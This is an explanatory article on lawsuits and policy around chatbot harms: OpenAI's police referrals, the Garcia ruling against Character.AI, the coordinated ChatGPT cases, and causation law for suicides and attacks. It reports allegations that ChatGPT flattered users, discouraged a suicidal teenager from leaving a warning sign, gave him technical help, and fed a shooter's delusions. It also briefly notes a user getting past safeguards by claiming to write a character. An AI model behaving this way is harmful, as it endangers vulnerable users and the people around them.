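On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). The limit applies even to details available on other websites, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This differs sharply from the company's reply after Las Vegas and suggests that OpenAI no longer thinks public availability makes an answer harmless. Historians and journalists will also get less detailed answers.

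In a case from April 2026, the chats may matter more as evidence than they did to the crime. Police in Florida arrested a man over the deaths of his roommate and the roommate's friend, both doctoral students at the University of South Florida in Tampa. Prosecutors say he asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body before the two disappeared. If so, the timing points to planning, as a search history might. Nothing made public so far suggests that the answer gave him more than a search would have.

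The authorities are asking for such records more often. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. These figures cover only requests made by governments, not cases in which OpenAI alerted the authorities itself.

### When should a company call the police?

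The argument for calling more often is that there may be no other warning if OpenAI keeps quiet. Classmates may notice a threat on social media and report it, but almost nobody except the company can read a conversation with ChatGPT. Even OpenAI's view is limited on ChatGPT business plans, which more than 9 million people use, because the terms mostly keep it from seeing conversations. A person in the AI industry told Mother Jones that those accounts are often "a total blind spot".

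On ordinary accounts, software scans messages and passes the worrying ones to trained reviewers, who can dismiss the case, close the account or send it on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI considers contacting the police only after that investigation. The process has these stages because attackers are extremely rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that the software catches nine in ten of them but wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. Among 800 million users, it would catch 720 people planning attacks and flag about 800,000 innocent people. Reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but they have only the chats to judge by, and novelists, frightened people and angry teenagers all write about violence.

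False alarms can do damage. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many of them, and that the police have often responded badly to reports that were correct. When Alex Taylor's father called the police about his son, who really was dangerous and ill, officers killed Alex. Monitoring also reduces privacy, even for people the police never visit. People who expect a chatbot's maker to report them may stop confiding in it, and then it can't refer them to crisis services. German nevertheless thinks that AI companies should be liable when their products encourage harm.

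The only published figure on referrals is hard to interpret. OpenAI says it made more than 200 to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion queries a day in the spring, so the total comes to roughly one referral per billion queries. To judge whether that is too many or too few, one would need to know how many accounts the reviewers looked at, what the police found when they followed up, and how many attackers OpenAI never referred. The company has promised to begin publishing a Community Safety Report in early 2027.

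The specialists who spoke to Mother Jones were unimpressed by OpenAI's decision to close the account in June 2025, which can look like a compromise between calling the police and doing nothing. One said that people who plan violence often work around a ban and keep going, as Van Rootselaar did. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought the company was trying to limit its own risk.

They have more confidence in threat assessment teams, which combine mental health and police expertise and gather information from several sources before deciding what to do. Such a team might have started by talking to her family rather than sending officers to her door. Nobody can know whether that would have stopped her, but the team could have considered both what OpenAI had read and what the local police remembered.

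## What have courts decided so far?

No court has yet decided whether American law required OpenAI to warn the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, and most disputes between families and chatbot companies are also undecided. Judges have ruled on whether one suit could go ahead, where others should be heard and, in one emergency, whether a man should have access to his account. Only the ruling in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, examines the industry's main legal defences in any detail.

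### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI, its two founders and Google asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit. At that stage Conway had to take Garcia's allegations as true, so she heard lawyers argue but took no evidence. In the order she signed on 20 May, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Conway explained that Garcia needed only to allege enough facts to make her claims plausible.

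She let nearly everything proceed, including claims for wrongful death, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida, that claim usually requires offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's contact with the app was through a screen. The alleged conduct was also directed at him, not his mother, who was not present.

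Conway's reasoning about duty may matter most to later cases. A business in Florida normally has no duty to prevent a person's suicide unless it has taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia's lawyers argued that the company's control over its app was enough, but Conway noted that they cited no authority for this. She did accept a broader argument, that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control that risk. She concluded that, on the facts alleged, releasing Character.AI to the public had created such a risk.

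The court also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and specialised computing power to the app, and that its employees had researched the dangers of the model the app was descended from. If so, Google might be liable as the maker of a defective component, or for knowingly helping Character.AI distribute a defective product. Google denied both.

Conway left open whether chatbot outputs are protected speech. She also did not decide whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders, and told them they could renew their objection after 90 days, once Garcia had had a chance to gather evidence on jurisdiction. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project, overstated the ruling by announcing that chatbot outputs "are not protected speech" and that the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction.

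### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

Product liability law developed around objects such as cars and water heaters. It appeals to plaintiffs because of strict liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Someone harmed by a service usually has to prove carelessness. The George Mason University slide presentation *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that some would call the product rules "highly punitive".

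OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, Focal News reports. The argument has some merit, since the model runs on the company's computers and writes a new answer for every user, and users don't receive a physical object. But the families have also sued for negligence, so a win for OpenAI on this point would narrow the cases without ending them.

Character.AI made the same argument to Conway, who had no clear definition of a product to apply. The leading summary of American product law defines a product as tangible property, but also counts things such as electricity if people distribute and use them similarly enough to tangible property. Courts have generally refused to count ideas and words, rejecting product claims that blamed a video game for a stabbing and *Dungeons & Dragons* books for a death. But a Florida trial court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a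 product when an injured person alleged that its design had distracted a driver.

Conway followed the reasoning in the Lyft case. She held that Character.AI is a product insofar as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms.

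This distinction works well for an age check but is much harder to apply to what Daenerys wrote. Conway connected the harmful conversations to the design by reasoning that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, that reasoning would cover every chatbot reply, since each depends on how the company built the model. Another judge might want a closer connection between a particular defect and a particular harm.

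The suits against OpenAI will test the distinction further. The first petition to group them in the California courts, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the alleged defects as a memory that stockpiles personal details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth), persistent efforts to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability. Engineers can switch off memory, which makes it look like part of a product, but sycophancy appears only in the model's words. The families reply that the model produced those words because of how OpenAI trained it. Matthew Bergman, whose firm represents several of the families, calls these choices "deliberate design decisions".

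Conway cited two California rulings from 2023 that differ on whether to treat social media as a product. A state judge found Facebook more like a service because it connects its users, but did not consider its recommendation algorithms. A federal judge handling suits over teenagers' use of social media examined what the platforms' features did and found the alleged defects comparable to those of physical goods. The reasoning about Facebook fits ChatGPT poorly, because ChatGPT does not exist to connect its users with each other. The federal judge's approach seems more useful, and it could treat some of ChatGPT's features as products but not others.

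### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts treat an award of damages for speech as a restriction too. Character.AI relied heavily on this protection. Its lawyer, Jonathan Blavin, cited earlier suits that had blamed suicides on *Dungeons & Dragons* and on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". "The medium makes no difference," he wrote, according to Courthouse News. Garcia answered that the amendment protects speech, not predictive text, as reported in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). She argued that even if the text counted as speech, the amendment would not protect the kind of output that had led a teenager to kill himself.

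Conway agreed with part of each side's case. She noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but that its maker can invoke its users' right to receive speech. The Supreme Court had similarly let a beer seller challenge a sales ban on behalf of the young men who could not buy from her. Character.AI still had to show that the output was speech, and Conway was not persuaded, because the company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining how they were alike.

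Conway's answer depended on whether the output expresses anything, and she drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. Barrett wrote that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human choice. Barrett was less sure about owners who ask an AI to remove "hateful" posts and let it work out which ones those are. Conway thought Character.AI was more like that AI, and said she was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech at that stage. She could have changed her mind later in the case, after hearing how the company trained its model.

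The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objected that she had overlooked the developers. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE argued that people make expressive decisions when they code, train and fine-tune a model, and that the model's output conveys their expression. This is at least partly right. Chai's founders said they had trained the model behind Eliza to be more emotional and engaging. But nobody at Character.AI decided that Daenerys should say "please do my sweet king", and a company that adopted FIRE's argument would come close to claiming that sentence as its own expression.

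A ruling that chatbot output is speech would make it much harder for families to win their cases, especially where their evidence is mostly what the chatbot wrote. Companies could still be held liable in some cases, because American law allows liability for some kinds of speech, such as fraud and true threats.

### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Because of it, a person defamed in an internet forum can generally sue whoever wrote the post but not the company that runs the forum. The protection does not cover material that the company created or helped create.

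A chatbot company looks more like an author than a forum, because no other person wrote the chatbot's sentences. ChatGPT's message to Adam Raine, "I see you", did not come from a third party. A company could argue that the output is really other people's information in a new arrangement, since the model learned from text written by other people and responds to whatever the user types.

The question is a little closer for companion apps, because users write many of the characters. A user's description of a cruel or seductive character is information from someone other than the company, and it affects the replies. Garcia alleged that even these custom characters depend mainly on Character.AI's own programming and training data.

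Conway's order does not discuss Section 230, so it gives other judges no direct guidance on that statute. The defendants had focused mostly on the speech and product arguments. Suing over design also helps plaintiffs avoid the statute. Conway quoted a recommendation, from a case against the dating app Grindr, that treated the lack of age detection as the company's own choice and not as something its users had said. That recommendation carries little weight because the parties ended the case before the court adopted it.

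This defence is also in some tension with FIRE's account of free speech. Lawyers can plead inconsistent defences, but a judge may not be very receptive to a company that calls a reply its own expression in one part of a motion and other people's information in another.

### The settlement with Character.AI and Google

The defendants wanted a higher court to review the order immediately. Conway refused in July 2025, partly because the case would go forward even if they won the appeal, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

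On 7 January 2026, the two sides in Garcia's suit told the court that they had agreed to settle. The agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability or details of the terms in the filings.

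No court has tried the facts of Sewell's death, and the settlement is not necessarily an admission of fault, though people often read settlements that way. A company may pay to avoid a trial, bad publicity or a damaging precedent even if it expects to win. A family may accept because a trial would mean reliving the death in public and perhaps getting nothing.

The settlement also ruled out an appeal in this case, so Conway's reasoning remains that of one trial judge, which other judges may follow or ignore. Soon after the order, the law professor Eric Goldman suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this might be "false hope" for plaintiffs. He also thought lawsuits might eventually destroy the AI industry. The evidence since then doesn't strongly favour either prediction.

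### The coordinated cases in California

Most of the suits over suicides after long use of ChatGPT are now before one judge in San Francisco. California lets its courts group cases from different counties if they raise common questions, so that the parties don't have to argue the same points in several courtrooms and risk conflicting rulings. Each family still has to prove the facts of its own case.

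In November 2025, lawyers for seven plaintiffs asked to group their suits with the one that Adam Raine's parents had already filed. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank, the executor for Suzanne Adams, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy did not give the opponents' reasons in his order, but the Raines had sued more than two months before the seven and had the most to lose from a delay.

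Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026, creating Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, and added four suits that had since arrived. Seven of the 12 cases concern deaths covered earlier: those of Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking, Joe Ceccanti, Austin Gordon and Suzanne Adams. The others include suits by Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, who are alive and say that ChatGPT harmed them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, cautions that the petition's account of the cases is partisan.

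National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the coordination as a sign that litigation over AI has "graduated" from individual complaints to large-scale product cases. That describes the procedure fairly, but coordination is little evidence of who will win. Murphy found only that the cases were complex and suitable for joint handling. OpenAI supported the petition, which it probably would not have done if it had considered grouping the cases a defeat.

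His order also froze the cases until a coordinating judge took over. Until then, neither side could file motions to force the other to hand over evidence or continue arguing about whether the complaints were legally sufficient. The job went to Judge Ethan Schulman. At a hearing on 24 July, lawyers told him that the roughly two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Swift expected the litigation to last for years.

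By early August, Schulman had appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a steering committee of six. He warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would replace them if they could not (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Microsoft is now a defendant alongside OpenAI. The number of suits had grown substantially, to 33, by 1 December, but was still well short of the lawyers' forecast.

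At that point, there was still no public report of a ruling on OpenAI's objections to the complaints or of a trial date. When KQED covered the proceeding on 1 December, the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible at all. Schulman's ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product will affect every case in the group, and the losing side can ask a state appeals court to review it. A published decision from that court would bind trial judges throughout California, so it would have far more authority than Conway's order.

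### Two orders from April 2026

Emily Lyons sued OpenAI in federal court on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, and the estate of his mother, Suzanne Adams, brought a case in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because of the state case. A federal court can do either in exceptional circumstances if a parallel state case will resolve the whole dispute.

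On 13 April, Seeborg refused to put the federal case on hold. In a passage quoted by The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. He doubted that the state case would settle both questions. He was deciding only whether the federal case had to wait, although Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes the ruling as a refusal "to dismiss or stay" the suit, which could make it sound like a second Garcia ruling. Two courts could now reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

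The same day, a state judge named Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account blocked until 6 May. The man's former girlfriend, who is suing anonymously, said he had just left a mental health facility and would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), accuses the company of "negligent entrustment", among other things. People usually bring this claim against someone who lends a car or a weapon to a person they should know is dangerous.

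Kahn also gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand the man's chat logs to the plaintiff's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. This may be the more important part of the order, because outsiders rarely get such evidence. The block changed little, since OpenAI had already suspended the account on 8 April, the day before she sued.

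OpenAI says it suspended the account as soon as it heard about the situation. The woman's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says the company had refused to act for months. Kahn did not need to settle this dispute, because a temporary order is meant to prevent harm while a case is pending.

### Suits still waiting for a ruling

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the attack at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If Florida law governs the case, the plaintiff can cite Conway's view that a company creating a foreseeable risk has to take precautions. She can also point out that strict liability in Florida protects foreseeable bystanders as well as users, if ChatGPT is a product.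 But Sewell was a user who died by suicide, and a judge may well find a shooting by a user less foreseeable.

The first seven Tumbler Ridge suits were filed in a federal court in California on 29 April 2026. They accuse OpenAI and Sam Altman of negligence, wrongful death, product liability, unfair competition, and aiding and abetting the attack, according to Edelson PC (2026), the firm that brought them. Aiding and abetting generally requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. OpenAI's staff had read some of Van Rootselaar's messages, but reading violent scenarios is different from knowing about a planned attack.

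OpenAI could also cite a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for an attack by the Islamic State, whose members had used the platform just like everyone else. Conway treated that case as different when she ruled on Google, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI's needs. The Tumbler Ridge families might make a similar argument about a chatbot that adapts its answers to each user.

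Newer suits over the same attack, filed by September, allege more specifically that officials responsible for OpenAI's public image, including its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this and accuses one of the opposing lawyers of making false claims, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the cases get far enough for the families to obtain internal emails and sworn testimony, that evidence could probably show who made the decision and why.

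In March, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan. The suit is the main test so far of a claim against Google as the maker of Gemini. Google may find it harder to blame another company's product than it did in Garcia's case, because it built and ran Gemini itself.

### The suits by nine states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. These eight states coordinated their suits and hired the same lawyers, but each filed in its own courts. These cases cannot join the California proceeding, so judges in nine states may rule differently on nearly the same questions.

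The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public by calling its products safe and reliable. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the complaints cite suicides and violence, along with bad medical and tax advice and AI agents that act against their users' wishes. Several states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Montana relies partly on its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. States used a similar strategy against Meta over teenagers and social media, which led to a large settlement in August.

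This kind of claim requires much less proof of causation than a wrongful death suit does. A private person who sues under Florida's consumer protection law, as Garcia did, has to prove a deceptive or unfair act, actual damages, and a causal link between them. A state enforcing its own consumer law can usually seek penalties and an order to stop the practice without proving that the deception injured any particular person. The deaths would then serve mainly as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were false.

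The states still have to identify statements that misled people, and some of their examples are better than others. An app-store rating that a product is suitable for 12-year-olds is specific, and parents rely on such ratings. The complaints also describe OpenAI's past as a nonprofit as part of a façade of safety, but that seems a much less likely reason for a parent to trust ChatGPT. The company also allegedly broke a promise to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research, which should be easier to check against its records.

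OpenAI will probably argue that its general assurances about safety are opinions, or that they were true of the great majority of conversations. To answer the second point, the states may need to show how often ChatGPT gives dangerous replies, which they can't do with a few terrible transcripts.

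## How do the two sides argue causation?

The states can win their consumer cases without proving that ChatGPT led to anyone's death, but each family has to show that the chatbot caused a particular death. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend on causation. American law divides causation into several tests, and a family has to pass all of them.

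### The legal tests

The first issue is cause in fact, meaning whether the death would have happened without the defendant's wrongful act. To decide this, a jury should usually imagine the same events with a chatbot made with reasonable care, rather than a world without chatbots.

The family only has to prove that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death. In Bromme v. Pavitt (1992), a case about a cancer that a doctor had missed, a California appeal court held that a wrongful death claim fails unless the patient would probably have survived with proper care. By the same reasoning, evidence that a safer chatbot would have given a suicidal teenager a 40 per cent chance of survival would not be enough.

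California juries usually apply this test by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that it contributed more than trivially, though it need not be the only cause. The state's Supreme Court endorsed this wording in Mitchell v. Gonzales (1991), after a 12-year-old drowned on an outing with a friend's family. The jury had found the adults careless but decided that their carelessness was not the "proximate cause". The court thought that term had confused the jurors.

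The substantial factor test suits suicide cases because suicide nearly always has several causes. Even under this test, though, a family normally can't prove causation if the death would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The main exception is when two causes were each sufficient alone, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house.

Proximate cause limits responsibility. If a taxi driver speeds and so drops off a passenger just when lightning strikes and kills him, the speeding is a cause in fact of the death, but no court would make the driver pay. The defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm that occurred, though not every detail of it.

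A superseding cause is a later act that ends the first person's liability, usually because it was independent and hard to foresee. A later act generally doesn't end liability if the risk of that act is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its master key lying about can't avoid liability for a theft just because the burglar chose to steal.

### When suicide breaks the chain

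American courts long treated suicide as a superseding cause in most cases. In Scheffer v. Railroad Company (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision lost his sanity and killed himself about eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railway could not have expected this, and that the man's own act was the proximate cause of his death.

Courts have since recognised exceptions. One covers hospitals, jails and others with custody of a person they know to be at risk. Another applies if the defendant's carelessness produced a state of mind in which the person could not resist the impulse to die. In Tate v. Canonica (1960), a California appeal court held that defendants who intend to cause serious mental distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the person could have resisted the impulse.

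This may be one reason why Adam Raine's parents now accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct, not only reckless indifference. But a company can deliberately relax a safety rule without intending its users to suffer, and nothing made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted that.

OpenAI could also cite Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988). A 24-year-old man killed himself after pastors had counselled him, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty. ChatGPT isn't a therapist either, so the decision may be useful against the claim that OpenAI failed to get Adam help, but it is much less useful against the claim that ChatGPT told him how to die.

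### Commonwealth v. Carter

The best-known case in which a court held that words caused a suicide is Michelle Carter's, in Massachusetts. She was 17 in July 2014, when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, killed himself at 18. She had sent him many messages urging him to do it and complaining when he delayed. In 2017 a judge sitting without a jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction two years later.

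Roy began the attempt, then became frightened and stopped, which in the judge's view broke the chain of events he had started. Carter, who was on the phone with him, then told him to go back. The judge found that this instruction, rather than the earlier messages, caused his death, and that Carter had a duty to get help for him because she had put him in danger. Nobody recorded the call, so the prosecution relied on what Carter later wrote to a friend about it.

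The Raines' lawyers could point to a similar hesitation. On 27 March 2025 Adam wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. But Adam died 15 days later, after another attempt and many more conversations, whereas Roy died soon after Carter's instruction. On Adam's last night ChatGPT gave him technical help and told him that his wish to die was not weakness, but the published excerpts contain nothing like an order to continue.

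Carter's case also depended on her state of mind. She knew Roy, understood the danger and acted recklessly, and the prosecution had to prove this beyond reasonable doubt. A court can't judge a language model's state of mind in that way, so the families have to find fault in decisions that OpenAI's staff made for hundreds of millions of users. The families do face a lower standard of proof, because a civil jury only has to find causation more likely than not. A California court is also free to ignore the Massachusetts decision.

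Deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, and Zane Shamblin's parents have brought a similar civil claim against OpenAI. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a note on their suit by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes the allegation that OpenAI did this by designing ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users. The parents may find it hardest to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately.

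### Would Adam Raine have died anyway?

OpenAI bases its denial that ChatGPT caused Adam's death on a "full reading of his chat history", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers cite two points relevant to cause in fact: his years of suicidal thoughts, and his statement to ChatGPT that he had found detailed information about suicide through another AI service and on a website.

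The boy had been suicidal since he was about 11, so he was plainly at risk, but he had also survived for some five years, which makes his history less helpful to OpenAI. The four attempts his parents describe all fall within two weeks, and the first came hours after ChatGPT had answered his practical questions. But on 10 March he told ChatGPT that he had made preparations many times and never been able to go through with it. If some of those occasions came before he first discussed methods with ChatGPT in January, they would support OpenAI's argument that the danger already existed, but the published messages don't show when they happened.

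The other sources matter mainly to the claim that ChatGPT supplied information. If Adam already had the same facts from a website, removing ChatGPT's answers might have changed little, although a website could not have checked his photograph on the last night. The other sources do not refute the claim that ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving a sign for his family to find, which no website is known to have done.

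That claim is the parents' most direct argument for cause in fact. If ChatGPT had encouraged him to leave the object in his room, or had said nothing, someone in the house might have discovered the danger within hours. OpenAI can reply that, by his own account, people had ignored him before, but the object would have been much harder to miss than the mark he had tried to show his mother.

The company's other main point is that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. This implies that he would have died even if the product had been more cautious. The argument is persuasive only if a more cautious product would also just have referred him to help. His parents want one that would have refused to discuss methods, ended the conversation or alerted somebody, and the failure of 100 referrals is little evidence of whether any of those measures would have saved him.

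The argument from timing is that Adam's use of ChatGPT grew after OpenAI changed the model's written rules. The *First Amended Complaint* describes an early rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm at all. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced this with instructions to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, and his messages containing self-harm language rose tenfold.

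The sequence is suggestive but is weak evidence on its own. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, so there is no record of heavy use under the old rule for comparison. He was asking about methods in January, before the second change. A teenager whose depression was getting worse might have written more and more to any chatbot that answered. It is also unclear how quickly new written rules affected the replies, because OpenAI had to train or instruct the model to follow them. The replies from the weeks on either side of 12 February would be better evidence than the number of chats. If ChatGPT answered similar questions more permissively after that date, the rule change probably mattered.

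### What could OpenAI have foreseen?

The 377 flags on Adam's messages are mainly evidence of foreseeability. They suggest that OpenAI had enough information to recognise the danger to him, whether or not any employee looked at it. They prove little about cause in fact until the family shows what would have happened if someone had acted on them. OpenAI did not yet offer alerts to parents in April 2025, and its stated policy that summer was not to refer self-harm cases to the police.

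OpenAI's count of its own referrals also helps the family. If ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, it must have produced that many replies suited to a person at risk. The company can hardly cite the count as evidence that ChatGPT responded carefully and also maintain that his suicide was unforeseeable.

The parents also rely on test results. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers in every test that asked a single question about instructions for self-harm, but its success rate fell to 73.5 per cent in longer conversations. OpenAI published the lower figure in August 2025, four months after Adam died, so it doesn't establish what the company knew while he was alive. But long conversations were a normal way to use ChatGPT, so the parents can argue that a careful company would have tested them before launch, and that seems right.

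If OpenAI should have guarded against the danger of suicide, it is hard to call that suicide a superseding cause. OpenAI can still invoke the older rule, though, and there is no reported decision on how California courts will apply it to a chatbot.

### Adam's own share of the fault

OpenAI's lawyers also blame the way he used the product. In a passage quoted by Futurism, they wrote that if anything can be called a cause, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Gizmodo lists the rules they say he broke, which required a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or getting around its safeguards.

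Only the word "unforeseeable" concerns proximate cause. In California, misuse is a complete defense to a product claim only if it was the sole cause of the harm and so extraordinary that the maker could not have foreseen it. Otherwise it reduces the damages. A company that forbids people to use its product for self-harm has evidently foreseen that some will try. Adam's excuse that he was building a character was also foreseeable, since ChatGPT had just offered to help if he was writing something.

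The missing permission and the breach of the terms therefore bear only on shared fault. A jury could decide, for example, that Adam was 20 per cent responsible and reduce an award of $10 million to $8 million. It would have to judge him as a 16-year-old, not as an adult who had read the contract. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Edelson is arguing for his clients, but he identifies the weakness in this part of the defence, because OpenAI controlled how ChatGPT answered users who broke the rules, including Adam on the last night.

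### When the user kills someone else

When a user attacks other people, the user's crime comes between the chatbot's responses and the deaths. Courts are more willing to treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, unless the defendant had reason to expect it, and they rarely impose a duty on one adult to control another. The two sides therefore argue over what the company knew and whether it had a duty to warn.

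Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the attack at Florida State University. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes two allegations she makes against OpenAI: that ChatGPT took part in the planning, and that the company failed to build a product that would alert a human when the police might need to investigate. The difference between the allegations matters because the law generally requires people not to create dangers for others, but seldom requires them to prevent dangers that others create.

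In response to the first accusation, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT had given "factual responses" available from many public sources and had not encouraged harm, Fortune (2026) reports. If Phoenix Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty, could have found the same answers in minutes, Joshi will struggle to show cause in fact from the information alone. She also alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions and helped convince him that violence can be necessary to bring about change. A search engine would not have done that, so this is probably the more promising claim if the chats support it. CyberScoop quotes her lawyers as pleading a "direct causal connection", which they still have to prove.

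The second accusation depends on foreseeability. Joshi's lawyers say that the conversations together would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that the shooter was planning to hurt people. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), an opinion article, objects that it was not obvious that he asked his questions with murderous intent. Even if the lawyers are right, there is no sign that a human read the conversations before the attack. The court may have to decide whether OpenAI should have built software to draw that conclusion.

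Joshi has also said that such attacks had happened before and that it was only a matter of time. That makes violence by some user foreseeable, but it falls well short of showing that OpenAI knew this user was dangerous. OpenAI's motion to dismiss, as summarised by Law360, relies on that difference. Joshi has separately had to answer a free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

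### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976) is the leading American decision on warning about another person's violence. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman, whom he didn't name but who was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

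The California Supreme Court held that when a therapist recognises, or by professional standards should recognise, that a patient poses a serious threat to another person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. That may mean warning the potential victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The duty arises from the special relationship between therapist and patient. The court accepted that confidentiality matters in therapy but held that it must yield when others are in danger.

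OpenAI says it has no such relationship with its users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the motion, in which the company denies having the same duty as "a psychotherapist whose patient makes a serious threat" against a readily identifiable person. Therapists choose and examine their patients and are trained to judge danger, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and uses software to screen their messages first.

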